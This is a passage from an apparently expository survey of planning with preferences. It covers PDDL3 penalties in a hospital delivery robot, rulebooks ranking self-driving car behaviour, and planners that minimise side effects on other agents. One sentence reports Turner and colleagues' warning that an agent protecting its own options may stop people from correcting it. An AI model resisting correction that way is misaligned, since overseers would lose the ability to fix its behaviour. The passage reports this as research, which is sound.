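       (is-violated on-time))))
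```

The goal is a hard constraint, so every plan must deliver all the parcels eventually. The word "preference" marks the formulas that a plan may violate, and the name after it lets the designer attach a penalty. "Is-violated" counts the violated preferences with a given name. The last lines define the metric, the number the planner should minimize. Here it is 10 for entering the ward plus 1 for each late parcel.

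| Plan | quiet-ward violations | on-time violations | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 1 | 0 | 10 × 1 + 0 = 10 |
| Around the ward | 0 | 8 | 10 × 0 + 8 = 8 |

The robot goes around the ward.

The position of "forall" determines how violations are counted. In Gerevini and Long's example, the preference is that every tourist should visit Paris. If "forall" comes before "preference", each tourist who misses Paris counts as a violation. If "forall" comes inside the preference, there is only one violation, however many tourists miss Paris. With the second form in the hospital file, the total penalty for lateness could never exceed 1. The robot would stay out of the ward however many parcels it had, but once one parcel was late it would have no reason to hurry with the rest.

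### From formulas to facts

PPLAN, the planner for LPP, rewrites its formulas after every action, a technique also available in TLPlan. This gives the planner little guidance, because the rewritten formula does not show which action would bring a preference closer to being satisfied. Baier, Hussell and colleagues (2006), in *Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences by Heuristic Search*, give this as their reason for using tracking automata in HPlan-P, the planner they entered in the competition. A tracking automaton is a finite machine that reads a history step by step and records how far a formula has been satisfied.

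Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith explain the method in *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences* with the preference "sometime-after (loaded x) (delivered x)", for every package x. The automaton needs to record whether a package has been loaded but not yet delivered. Suppose packages A and B are waiting in a depot. Neither has been loaded, so the formula is true for both, and both are in an accepting state. When the robot loads A, an update rule moves A to a state that is not accepting, while B stays in the accepting state. When the robot delivers A, another rule moves A back to the accepting state.

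HPlan-P stores these automaton states as extra facts in the planning problem, as in the patrol robot example. It adds another fact that is true when the automaton accepts, so the temporal preference becomes a preference about the last state.

One automaton covers all the packages, with the package as a parameter. Two other planners, MIPS-XXL and MIPS-BDD, expanded each formula into separate copies for individual objects. In the production-scheduling domain Openstacks, they solved only the first two problems. The third already has about 120 preferences.

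To decide which partial plan to extend, HPlan-P solves a simplified problem in which actions never make a fact false. It applies all possible actions at once, layer by layer, and notes how soon the goals and the accepting facts appear. One of its estimates, the discounted metric, is

D(r) = M(s₀) + Σᵢ (M(sᵢ₊₁) − M(sᵢ)) rⁱ,

where M(sᵢ) is the metric in layer i and r is between 0 and 1. If the metric is 10 now, 6 after one layer and 2 after two, then with r = 0.5 the estimate is 10 − 4 − 2 = 4. The second improvement counts half as much as the first, because preferences that take longer to satisfy in the simplified problem are probably harder to satisfy in the real one.

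HPlan-P first looks for any plan that reaches the hard goals. It then searches again for a plan with a better metric value, discarding partial plans that it estimates cannot lead to one. If the estimate is optimistic, like PPLAN's, HPlan-P never discards the best plan. Baier and colleagues mostly used an estimate without this guarantee in their experiments, because it worked better. In Openstacks, the planner improved on its first plan in 18 of 20 problems with this estimate, compared with 2 of 20 with the optimistic estimate or with no discarding.

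### The competition and later planners

*5th International Planning Competition* (Gerevini, 2006) reports that the competition had 978 problems and 12 planners, five of which could handle the new features of PDDL3. In the track for preferences over whole histories, SGPlan5 came first and HPlan-P second in all five domains. SGPlan5, which divides a problem into parts, solves them separately and combines the solutions, also won the overall prize for planners that do not guarantee the best plan. Baier and colleagues did their own 15-minute runs on the same domains, with 20 problems in each. The number of problems for which they found plans ranged from 3 in Trucks to all 20 in TPP, a domain in which trucks buy goods at markets and bring them to depots.

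*On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) replaces the automata with at most two extra facts per preference. For "sometime φ", a fact called "violated" is true at the start, and any action that makes φ true removes it. For "sometime-before φ ψ", a second fact records that ψ has been true. If an action makes φ true while that fact is still false, it also makes "violated" true. After the last ordinary action, the plan must include one more action for each preference, either "collect" or "forgo". "Collect" has zero cost but is possible only if the plan satisfied the preference. "Forgo" has a cost equal to the penalty. The total cost of the actions then includes all the penalties, so any planner that minimises action costs can handle PDDL3 preferences without changes to its code.

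Percassi and Gerevini tested this on the 100 problems from the 2006 track. A planner's score on each problem was the lowest known cost divided by the cost of its own plan, so the maximum total was 100. The best planner using the new method, a version of LAMA, scored 78.51. LPRPG-P, which handles preferences directly through automata, scored 69.78.

In TPP, however, LPRPG-P was far ahead, with 18.74 points out of 20 to LAMA's 8.34. It did better on preferences about the last state, which generally carried heavier penalties in the problem files. On "always" preferences alone, LAMA scored 20 to LPRPG-P's 7, and on "at-most-once" preferences alone, it scored 19 to LPRPG-P's 2. Different weights could therefore have changed which planner did better in this domain.

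Newer compilers have concentrated on hard constraints. TCORE, from 2021, works backwards from each PDDL3 constraint to find what must be true before an action for that action to satisfy or break it, then builds those conditions into the action without making plans longer. Plan4Past similarly compiles formulas about the past, which a planner can evaluate from the current step and the one before. A related language, PAC, puts constraints on a plan's actions instead of its states, which Gerevini and Long left out. These changes make formulas easier to plan with, but a designer who wants preferences still has to choose the weights.

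### Twelve parcels

Suppose four more parcels arrive at the hospital store, and the designer adds p9 to p12 to the list of objects but changes nothing else. The route around the ward now has a penalty of 12, while the route through it still has a penalty of 10, so the robot goes through the ward where patients are sleeping. If the designer meant staying out of the ward to take priority regardless of the number of parcels, the written ranking was already wrong with eight parcels, but the designer could not have discovered this from any plan for eight.

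The ward penalty also applies only once. An "always" preference is either true or false of a history, and PDDL3 does not measure how badly a plan violates it. After the robot has entered the ward, it can go in and out all night without further penalty. Gerevini and Long suggest that a later version could count the time during which an "always" preference is violated.

The 2006 competition itself contained weights that could fail in this way. Gerevini and Long, in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, describe a TPP problem in which trucks should store as much as possible of each type of goods. There are four levels of storage, and since PDDL3 preferences have no grades, the designers imitated grades with three yes-or-no preferences. These have weights of 12, 10 and 8, and the combined penalties are:

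| Level stored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 30 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Another preference, with the highest weight in the problem, requires that the stored level of goods4 never exceed that of goods5. Each level that goods4 reaches before goods5 adds a penalty of 13. Gerevini and Long consider the case where only two levels of goods5 are available. Raising goods4 from level 2 to level 3 would then remove a penalty of 2 but add one of 13, so the planner leaves goods4 at level 2. But if no market sold goods5 at all, storing one level of goods4 would remove penalties of 18 and add one of 13. The planner would then violate the most heavily weighted preference to reduce its total penalty by 5, provided that buying and storing goods4 violated no other preference.

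Changing the unit of measurement can have the same effect as changing a weight. In another of Gerevini and Long's examples, a worker has to finish three jobs and would also like a coffee break, preferably with colleagues, and time to review a paper. The planner minimises a metric that adds 5 for each hour, 4 for not taking a break with colleagues, 2 for taking no break at all and 1 for leaving the paper unreviewed. A four-hour plan with none of the extras scores 20 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 27. An eight-hour plan with all of them scores 40, and a six-hour plan with the review and a solitary break scores 34. Skipping all the extras adds 7, the same as 1 hour and 24 minutes of work. If the domain file measured time in minutes and the metric stayed as it was, skipping them would add only as much as 84 seconds of work.

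### Penalties that apply every time

PDDL3 also allows a preference in an action's precondition, for a condition that should ideally be true when the action begins. The penalty applies each time the plan performs the action while the condition is false. If this happens three times, "is-violated" is 3.

In the hospital problem, the designer could move the rule about the ward from the list of constraints to the precondition of the robot's movement action, as a preference that the destination not be the ward. The weight stays at 10. Suppose the twelve parcels need two trips through the ward, with the robot returning by the long route in between. The two entries now add 20 to the penalty, while late parcels would add 12, so the robot stays out. With the rule in the list of constraints, the two entries together add 10, so the robot goes in.

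Specialists can overlook this difference when they describe their own weights. Baier and colleagues give an example with a penalty of 40 for picking up a heavy block and 20 for not leaving a truck at the depot, and say the first preference is twice as important as the second. But the first preference is in the precondition of the "pickup" action, so, as they note on the same page, a plan violates it each time it picks up a heavy block. A plan that picks up five heavy blocks incurs a penalty of 200 for them, ten times the maximum of 20 for the truck.

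The competition's TPP problem has such a preference too, with a weight of 1 for each drive that leaves purchased goods at a market. This is one of the lowest weights in the file, but fourteen such drives add a larger penalty than one violation of the 13-point rule about goods5. A designer comparing the importance of two preferences therefore has to estimate how often a plan could violate each.

### Larger weights and the case for trade-offs

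The obvious way to fix the hospital file is to increase the weight on the ward penalty. A weight of 1,000 would keep the robot out as long as there were fewer than 1,000 parcels. Gerevini and Long point out that this can be hard in general, because the weight has to exceed the largest total that the competing terms could reach, and for quantities such as fuel or time the designer may not know that maximum.

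To make a preference C more important than the length of the plan, the PDDL3 report suggests minimizing (is-violated C) + 1 − 1/T, where T is the total time. If T is at least 1, then 1 − 1/T is between 0 and 1, so no saving of time can make up for violating C. The report claims that a plan that satisfies C always scores better than one that violates it, but this is false if T can be less than 1. Suppose the domain measures time in hours, and the choice is between a 15-minute plan that violates C and a 30-minute plan that satisfies it. The first scores 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 and the second 1 − 2 = −1, so the planner chooses the plan that violates C. If the domain measures time in minutes, the scores are about 1.93 and 0.97, and the planner chooses the plan that satisfies C.

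The same idea works for parcels without this problem, because parcels come in whole numbers. If n parcels are late, a penalty of n/(n + 1) grows with each one but never reaches 1, so a ward penalty of 1 is always larger. A hard constraint would also keep the robot out of the ward, but would leave it without a plan if the only way to the pharmacy was through the ward.

All these repairs assume that the ward should come first, whatever else is lost. Many preferences allow trade-offs, which penalties can express and a strict order of priority cannot. In Gerevini and Long's example, an airline would rather use every plane, to spread the wear, than save 100 units of fuel. If using every plane had strict priority, the planner would burn any amount of fuel to get the last one into the air. A penalty for leaving planes idle lets the airline limit how much extra fuel the planner will burn. Gerevini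 and Long suggest making this penalty 100 times the weight of a unit of fuel, but the two plans would then tie when the saving is exactly 100 units. The airline therefore needs a slightly larger penalty, and the planner will still leave a plane idle if that saves enough fuel.

Penalties also make any two plans comparable, which the competition's organisers needed to rank the entrants. Gerevini and Long left conditional preferences and priorities to future versions.

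The hospital designer may likewise have meant literally that one disturbance of the ward is as bad as ten late parcels. In that case, the robot is right to go in when twelve parcels would otherwise be late. But a designer who chose 10 only because it was more than the eight parcels on the list would have written the same file.

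## Ranking rules by priority: self-driving cars

The designer of the hospital robot had to guess a weight large enough to put the sleeping patients before any number of late parcels. A rule that compares plans on the most important preference first, such as LPP's lex, needs no such weight. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar method that engineers at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, used to specify their cars' behaviour. Driving rules often conflict. For example, when an obstacle appears too close for a car to stop, the only way to avoid a crash may be to cross a double solid line.

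### How a rulebook ranks histories

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives each history a score, where 0 means full compliance and higher scores mean worse violations. The history includes the movements of everyone else on the road. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds the car spends above the limit, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Censi and colleagues advise against yes-or-no scores, because a car that has to break a rule should still break it as little as possible. The hospital robot's penalty was yes-or-no, so the robot could go in and out of the ward all night and be penalized only once.

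A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder of priority over them. One rule may rank above another, two rules may have equal rank, or the designer may leave them unranked. A history x is at least as good as a history y if:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ of strictly higher priority with r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. Censi and colleagues prove that this relation is always a preorder, and that two histories tie only if they have the same score on every rule. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) still uses this definition.

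Suppose a truck is parked at the side of the road. If the car stays in its lane, it passes 40 cm from the truck, and each centimetre it moves over the centre line adds a centimetre of clearance. Three rules apply, adapted from an example by Censi and colleagues. The blockage score is 1 if the car gets stuck behind the truck and 0 otherwise. The clearance score is the number of centimetres by which the gap falls short of 100. The lane-keeping score is the number of centimetres by which the car crosses the line. Blockage has priority over the other two rules, which are not ranked against each other.

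| Manoeuvre | Blockage | Clearance | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Swing out over the line | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Waiting ranks last even though it has a perfect score on two of the three rules. Squeezing past is worse than waiting on clearance but better on blockage, which has higher priority, so squeezing past is at least as good as waiting. Waiting is not at least as good as squeezing past, because it is worse on blockage and no rule ranks above blockage. Squeezing past is therefore strictly better than waiting, and swinging out is too, by the same reasoning. Squeezing past and swinging out are incomparable, because each is worse than the other on one rule and they tie on blockage, the only rule with high enough priority to make up for that.

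The order of the last two rules determines whether the car leaves its lane. In tests of nuTonomy's planner, the car stayed in its lane when lane keeping ranked above clearance and crossed the line when clearance ranked higher.

Censi and colleagues expect designers to refine rulebooks in steps like this. A government could set the rules and priorities for safety and liability, and manufacturers could add the rest. The paper proves that three kinds of change never reverse a strict preference between histories: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one score, and adding a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule higher up can reverse earlier preferences. nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules in 2019, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals".

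### Priorities over temporal formulas

Rulebooks developed partly from minimum-violation planning, which Jana Tumova, Emilio Frazzoli and others worked on in papers from 2013. Frazzoli also co-wrote the rulebooks paper. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) describes such planning as deciding which low-priority constraints to violate. If a rulebook puts all its rules in a single order of priority, with no ties, it ranks histories in the same order as minimum-violation planning.

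According to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), earlier planners with prioritised LTL formulas measured how long the system spent violating each formula. By that measure, three seconds with one wheel over the line are as bad as three seconds with the whole car in the oncoming lane. A rulebook instead lets the designer choose a separate measure for each rule.

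In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) rank a robot's ethical values by priority. Each value is an LTLf formula, and the designer sorts the values into levels. To compare two plans, the planner checks which values each one satisfies at the top level, and moves down a level only if there is no difference. In one version, a plan wins a level if it satisfies every value the other plan does and at least one more. In another, it wins if it satisfies more values.

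Grandi and colleagues give the example of a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds somebody in its way. It can ask the person to move, which delays the delivery, or sound an air horn, which is annoying, and dangerous near an operating theatre. The robot's first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. The delivery goals, to arrive and to arrive without delay, form a separate level that the designer can move up or down the order. If they rank third, the robot asks the person to move. For an urgent delivery, the designer can rank them second, and the robot then uses the horn unless it is near the theatre. If they ranked first, they would override even the value about danger, so Grandi and colleagues recommend excluding that setting.

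A computer can compare two given plans in polynomial time by simulating both and checking each formula. But deciding whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether the robot faces a conflict, meaning that no plan satisfies every value. These problems are in the same class as finding an optimal plan in LPP.

The paper's argument that PSPACE is enough to look for a better plan has a gap. Its algorithm tries every plan up to a length limit and stores two whole plans at a time, so it needs little memory only if plans are short. But with short plans, the problem is in the easier class NP, as in LPP. Very long plans would need a method that never stores a whole plan, like the one for LPP.

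Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system has difficulty expressing values that plans satisfy by degree. One blast of the horn violates the second value as completely as fifty do, and a one-minute delay counts the same as an hour's delay. A rulebook can distinguish these cases because it scores how badly a history violates each rule, but the scores do not determine how much violation of one rule equals a given violation of another.

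### One centimetre over the line

Suppose the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance. The car then passes the truck with a 40 cm gap. If the truck were wider and left a gap of 10 cm, the car would still not put a wheel over the line, because the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. If clearance ranks first, the car moves the full 60 cm over the line, even if 59 cm would leave almost as much clearance.

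Human drivers can judge such cases differently. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of videos of a car driving through the same scene in two ways, and asked which was more reasonable. In one pair, the first car came far too close to a vehicle on its right, while the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The study's rulebook ranked the first car's driving higher because it gave staying on the correct side of the road priority over keeping clear of other vehicles, but all 14 raters chose the second car.

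The same problem can affect collisions. In one of nuTonomy's tests, two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. With the test's limit on braking, the car needed almost 13 m to stop, and the vehicles were moving towards it. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this gave the car more distance to slow down. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two, and gave avoiding collisions that were the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by others. The car now stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle that was driving the wrong way. Under this ranking, the slightest scrape that is the car's fault counts as worse than a high-speed crash that is not.

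One repair is to ignore small violations of the higher rule. Helou and colleagues suggest learning a threshold from data. Wongpiromsarn includes a threshold in each rule, along with a way to handle uncertainty about what other road users will do. For a planned trajectory τ, the adjusted score is

r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0),

where r_τ is the rule's uncertain score, ρ is a risk measure that turns it into one number, and γ is the threshold. Without a threshold, two trajectories would rarely have exactly the same risk of collision, so the collision rule would settle almost every comparison and the lower rules would hardly matter.

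The truck scene has no uncertainty, so ρ is just the score. If lane keeping comes first with a threshold of 20 cm, the car crosses the line by 20 cm and passes the truck with 60 cm of clearance. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends entirely on the threshold. The car uses all 20 cm whenever that gains any clearance, and it won't cross further to make up a shortfall in clearance, however large.

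The designer must also choose the risk measure. Suppose one trajectory has a 1% chance of causing damage of 100, and another is certain to cause damage of 2. The first has lower expected damage (1 versus 2) but higher worst-case damage (100 versus 2). Wongpiromsarn's method works with either measure, and the designer can use different measures for different rules.

### Rules left unranked

With clearance and lane keeping unranked, every position from 0 to 60 cm over the line is incomparable with every other. The planner still has to pick one, and might take the first path it finds. Censi and colleagues see this as useful freedom to settle details the specification's writers do not care about. But designers may also leave rules unranked because the comparison is difficult, as in Wongpiromsarn's example of the safety of property against the safety of animals. A rulebook represents indifference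 and difficulty in the same way. At nuTonomy, developers added priorities until the order was complete, so they would have had to settle any hard question a regulator left open.

Giving two rules equal rank does not solve the problem. Under the definition, only a better score on a strictly higher rule can make up for a worse score. To trade one rule against its equal, the designer has to merge them, for instance by adding their scores with weights, and so has to choose weights again.

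Software can also rank rules that the designer left unranked, as a side effect of a formula meant for something else. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, calculates a total error for each history. Each violated rule adds 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules with lower priority. For four rules in a line, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so violating one rule is worse than violating all those below it. Suppose a designer leaves two rules unranked against each other, and the first has three comfort rules below it while the second has none. Their weights are 8 and 1. If the designer had written the three comfort rules as one, the weights would be 2 and 1, so they depend on how finely the designer divided up passenger comfort.

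Partial priorities can produce a cycle, though not in a rulebook. Kulkarni and Fu study robots whose users rank only some outcomes. Under their definition, one history is strictly better than another if at least one of its best outcomes is preferred to one of the other's, and none of the other's best outcomes is preferred to one of its own. Suppose a user prefers visiting room A to B, C to D, and E to F, and ranks nothing else. A history that visits A and F beats one that visits B and C, because the user prefers A to B. Visiting B and C beats visiting D and E, because the user prefers C to D. But visiting D and E beats visiting A and F, because the user prefers E to F, so none of the three is best. Kulkarni and Fu present their relation as a preorder, but this example shows that it need not be one.

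### Comparing rulebooks with human judgement

*The Reasonable Crowd* has 92 traffic scenes and 576 ways of driving through them. Sixty-five raters recruited online compared 1,682 pairs of videos and gave 40,560 answers. Each rater had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. Helou and colleagues used the answers to calculate an overall score for each video, and counted the higher-scoring of two videos as the crowd's choice. The cars broke four rules per video on average, and only about 4% of videos had no violations. All the scenes had sunny weather and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users did not react to the car. In some videos, it was unclear whether a collision had happened.

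Experts wrote a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. It could not rank 118 pairs, mostly because its designers had not ranked clearance on the left against clearance on the right. Raters still had preferences in such cases. In one, 11 of 14 chose the car that kept further from the vehicle on its left. On the pairs it could rank, the rulebook matched the crowd's choice 78.9% of the time. Helou and colleagues ranked the rest with a small decision tree trained on the crowd's choices, and agreement across all pairs was 78.4%. A random forest, a learned model that is much harder to interpret, reached 82.3%. The median rater agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time.

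The rulebook cannot agree with every rater, because raters disagree with each other. But on the 763 pairs where more than 90% of the raters chose the same video, the rulebook with the decision tree was wrong about 13% of the time, compared with 7% for the random forest. Differences in taste cannot explain these errors, which make up roughly a quarter of the rulebook's total. Some came from the rules themselves. In one scene, the rule about pedestrians beside the road required so much space that the rulebook ranked a lane change higher, though none of the 14 raters thought it was the more reasonable choice.

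Average agreement also counts all mistakes equally. In another scene, the car hit a pedestrian in one video and a vehicle in the other. The random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable, while the rulebook and 29 of 34 raters chose hitting the vehicle. Strict priority guarantees the rulebook's choice whenever the two rules conflict, but a learned model has no such guarantee, even if it agrees with people more often overall.

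Chang and colleagues tested a newer rulebook on the same data. They sorted 19 rules into groups and ranked the groups, since 19 rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders. They left out the rules on progress and comfort, which they could not test with this data. The rulebook agreed with the crowd 80.9% of the time. Wongpiromsarn co-wrote this study, *The Reasonable Crowd* and the original rulebooks paper, so the evidence does not come from independent researchers.

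When Chang and colleagues kept the safety-critical rules on top and chose the best order of the other groups separately for each scene, agreement rose to 86%. This figure measures how well the orders fit answers the researchers already had, so it does not predict agreement in new scenes. It also means that, with those rules and groups, no order would have matched the remaining 14% of the crowd's choices.

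The best order varies from scene to scene. In one scene, several pedestrians walk close to the car, and the default priorities favour swerving to give them more room. Most raters wanted the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the lack of space. Chang and colleagues changed the priorities for this scene, but suggest that it might be better to distinguish violations the car causes from those that others cause.

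The wording of the rules matters too. Chang and colleagues tried using the direction the car was facing, instead of its future path, to decide whether a nearby vehicle was in front, to the left or to the right. This changed only 23 of the rulebook's choices, but in 251 cases it changed which rule decided the comparison. The main argument for rulebooks over learned models is that engineers can point to the rule behind each choice, but in most of these cases the explanation changed even though the choice stayed the same.

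## Goals that leave things out: a delivery truck and the wildlife around it

If a rulebook has no rule about farm animals, a car that scares a herd of cows ranks the same as one that does not. A final-state goal such as "the truck is at the factory" leaves out even more, because it covers only one fact about the world. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) study the damage that such goals allow. They define a side effect as any change a plan makes to the state that the goal does not explicitly specify, and look for plans that reach the goal with as few harmful side effects as possible.

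### A truck that leaks oil

In the main example, a robot truck has to cross a grid to reach a factory. It leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, the oil cuts the animals off from all three places.

The truck can also clean as many as three cells. In one plan that uses this ability, the beaver can still get to the tree and the raccoon to the fountain, although the raccoon has to change its planned route. The wood remains out of reach. Both plans satisfy the goal, which mentions only the truck.

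The truck finishes its whole plan before any animal moves. Klassen and colleagues compare this to roommates sharing a kitchen, who each cook alone but should leave the kitchen fit for whoever uses it next.

### Three measures

Klassen and colleagues measure side effects in three ways:

- The fluent count is the number of fluents that have a different value at the end of the plan than at the start, leaving out the changes that the goal asked for.
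- The policy score is about other agents' habits. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action in each state it covers. The designer supplies a list of goals, each with a policy that could reach it before the truck moved. The score is the total weight of the policies that no longer reach their goals.
- The goal score is about what other agents can still do by any means. The designer supplies a list of goals, each with an agent who could reach it before the truck moved. The score is the total weight of the goals that have become unreachable for their agents.

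In symbols, if plan π ends in state s, its goal score is

Σ w(G, i) · U(G, i, s),

where the sum covers every listed goal G and its agent i, w is the weight, and U is 1 if agent i has no way to reach G from s and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1, driving straight to the factory has a goal score of 3. The plan with cleaning has a goal score of 1, for the wood, and a policy score of 2, because it also breaks the raccoon's planned route. If an agent cannot reach a goal at all, then no policy will get it there, so every blocked goal also means a broken policy. The reverse is not true.

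The fluent count does not need a list of neighbours and their goals, but it treats all changes as equally bad. Suppose a household robot can get through a room either by moving a chair or by knocking over a vase. Moving the chair changes two fluents, one for its old position and one for its new one, while breaking the vase changes only one. A planner that minimises the count will break the vase. Klassen and colleagues point out that a designer could give the vase a greater weight, but a designer who remembers to do that could have included the vase in the goal instead.

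Weights in the goal score can stand for importance or for probability. Suppose the next animal to move will want the tree with probability 0.5, the fountain with probability 0.3 and the wood with probability 0.2. The plan with cleaning then scores 0.2, the probability that the truck has made the next animal's goal impossible.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a similar trade-off for an agent that does not yet know its true objective. At each step, there is a probability p that a person reveals it. Until then, the agent does best by maximising the reward

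R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V\*(s)]

and discounting the future by an extra factor of 1 − p. E is the average over all the objectives R that the person might reveal, and V\*(s) is the most the agent could earn from state s once it knew R. The sooner the agent expects to learn the objective, the more it should care about keeping its options open.

Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that protects its own options may stop people from correcting it. They exclude this danger from their model by assuming that the agent's behaviour doesn't affect when the person tries to correct it. Klassen and colleagues give another reason to consider everyone's options. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still use it later, but shorter agents can't.

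### Turning side effects into costs

To find plans with low scores, Klassen and colleagues add actions that charge for side effects, much like the "collect" and "forgo" actions for PDDL3 preferences. For the fluent count, the translation has four steps:

1. Add a fluent "ended", which is false at the start, and make "not ended" a precondition of every ordinary action.
2. Add an action "end", which is possible only when the original goal is true. It makes "ended" true, so the truck can do nothing more.
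3. For each fluent f outside the goal, add two actions that are possible only after "end". One is free and requires f to have its initial value. The other costs 1 and requires f to have changed. Either one makes a new fluent, "noted f", true.
4. Replace the goal with "ended" and "noted f" for every f outside the original goal.

Ordinary actions have zero cost. Suppose the model has fluents only for the truck's position and the oil on each cell, and the truck fouls four cells and cleans three of them. The plan's cost is 2, with 1 for the remaining oil and 1 for the truck having left its starting point, a change that the goal did not mention. Without cleaning, the cost would be 5. The lowest-cost plan is therefore the one that leaves the fewest fluents changed. Klassen and colleagues make the planner check the fluents in a fixed order so that it doesn't waste time trying the same checks in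 different orders.

Because the truck's own moves don't count against a plan, the planner will choose a detour of any length to avoid one extra change. It will also never give up the original goal, so the truck would still go to the factory even if every route there cut off all the animals.

For the policy score, the designer describes each policy with a plan, such as the raccoon's route to the fountain. The translation works backwards through this plan to find the condition under which its last action would succeed, then its last two actions, and so on. For the whole route, the condition is that the raccoon is at its starting point and every cell along the way is free of oil. After "end", the planner can use an action with no penalty if any of these conditions is true. Otherwise, the penalty is the policy's weight.

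The goal score is harder to compute because the planner has to find the animals' routes itself. When the truck has reached the factory, a "clone" action copies the value of every fluent. A "reset" action then restores this state and switches control to one animal, and the planner searches for actions that take the animal to its goal. If the animal can't get there, the planner adds a penalty equal to the goal's weight. It then resets the state and tries the next goal.

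### What the planners found

Klassen and colleagues tested the measures on the wildlife problem and on problems adapted from three competition domains, in which planes carry passengers, robots paint floor tiles and hoists store crates. All weights were 1. The table gives the results for the wildlife problem and one of the tile-painting problems. A dash means the paper does not report a figure.

| Problem | What the planner minimised | Fluents changed | Policies broken | Goals blocked | Planning time (seconds) |
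|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | nothing extra | 17 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 |
| Wildlife | fluent count | 13 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 20.2 |
| Wildlife | policy score | – | 1 of 3 | – | 6.5 |
| Wildlife | goal score | – | – | 1 of 3 | 38.0 |
| Floor tiling | nothing extra | 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Floor tiling | fluent count | 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 16.9 |
| Floor tiling | policy score | – | 0 of 4 | – | 9.2 |
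| Floor tiling | goal score | – | – | 0 of 2 | 56.4 |

In the wildlife problem, minimising the number of changed fluents prevented four changes but helped no animal. In the floor-tiling problem, it cut the changes from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that ordinary planning had left reachable. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues explain in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that robots in this domain get in each other's way because no robot can stand on a painted tile. One painted tile can therefore do more harm than several other changes together.

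The policy score gave a good result for the animals in much less time than the goal score. Every blocked goal also breaks a policy, so the plan that broke one policy can have blocked at most one goal, which is as good as the plan that took 38 seconds to find. However, the plan that breaks the fewest policies doesn't always block the fewest goals. In one storage problem, the ordinary plan broke three policies, the fewest possible, but blocked two goals that other plans left reachable.

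Across the ten different problems, ordinary plans broke 40 of the 52 listed policies. Minimising the fluent count reduced this to 33, and minimising the policy score reduced it to 11. Ordinary plans blocked only 6 of the 27 listed goals, and none in seven of the problems, so minimising the goal score could do little better. Klassen and colleagues caution that such numbers depend heavily on the domain.

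Irrelevant objects also slow the method down. In a storage problem, adding two duplicates of every object except the agents increased the time to translate the problem and minimise the number of fluents from about 8 seconds to more than 3½ minutes.

### What the measures miss

The policy and goal scores protect only what is on the designer's list. The truck can clean three cells, and if it uses all three for the beaver and the raccoon, a duck that nobody listed may no longer be able to reach the pond. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that protecting some goals could lead a robot to disrupt other goals more, and that somebody could use the same techniques to restrict other agents on purpose.

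The goal score checks each goal separately, starting from the same state. If one egg is left in a shared kitchen, each roommate could still make an omelette, so the score is perfect even though only one of them can use the egg. The score also counts a goal as reachable no matter how long a detour it requires. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a later version could include the extra effort required of other agents.

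All three measures depend only on the plan's final state, so the patrol robot gets the same scores whether or not it shuts the technician in the server room along the way. They also assume that nobody else acts during the plan. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider robots that act at the same time. In their example, one warehouse robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without causing trouble, but several doing so at once block the way for people.

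Their method divides the joint penalty among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it, for instance by carrying a smaller shelf. Each robot then plans again with its own share of the penalty. A robot that could not have reduced the penalty still gets a share. If the penalty is 10, the highest possible, and only one of two robots could have avoided it, that robot gets about 6.7 and the other about 3.3.

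### Harm that builds up

*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) studies side effects that depend on the whole history. For example, people may forgive a car that splashes them once, but not one that does it all the time. The car's model includes its position and speed and the puddles and pedestrians nearby. It leaves out how many puddles the car has already driven through, because the car does not need that number to find its way.

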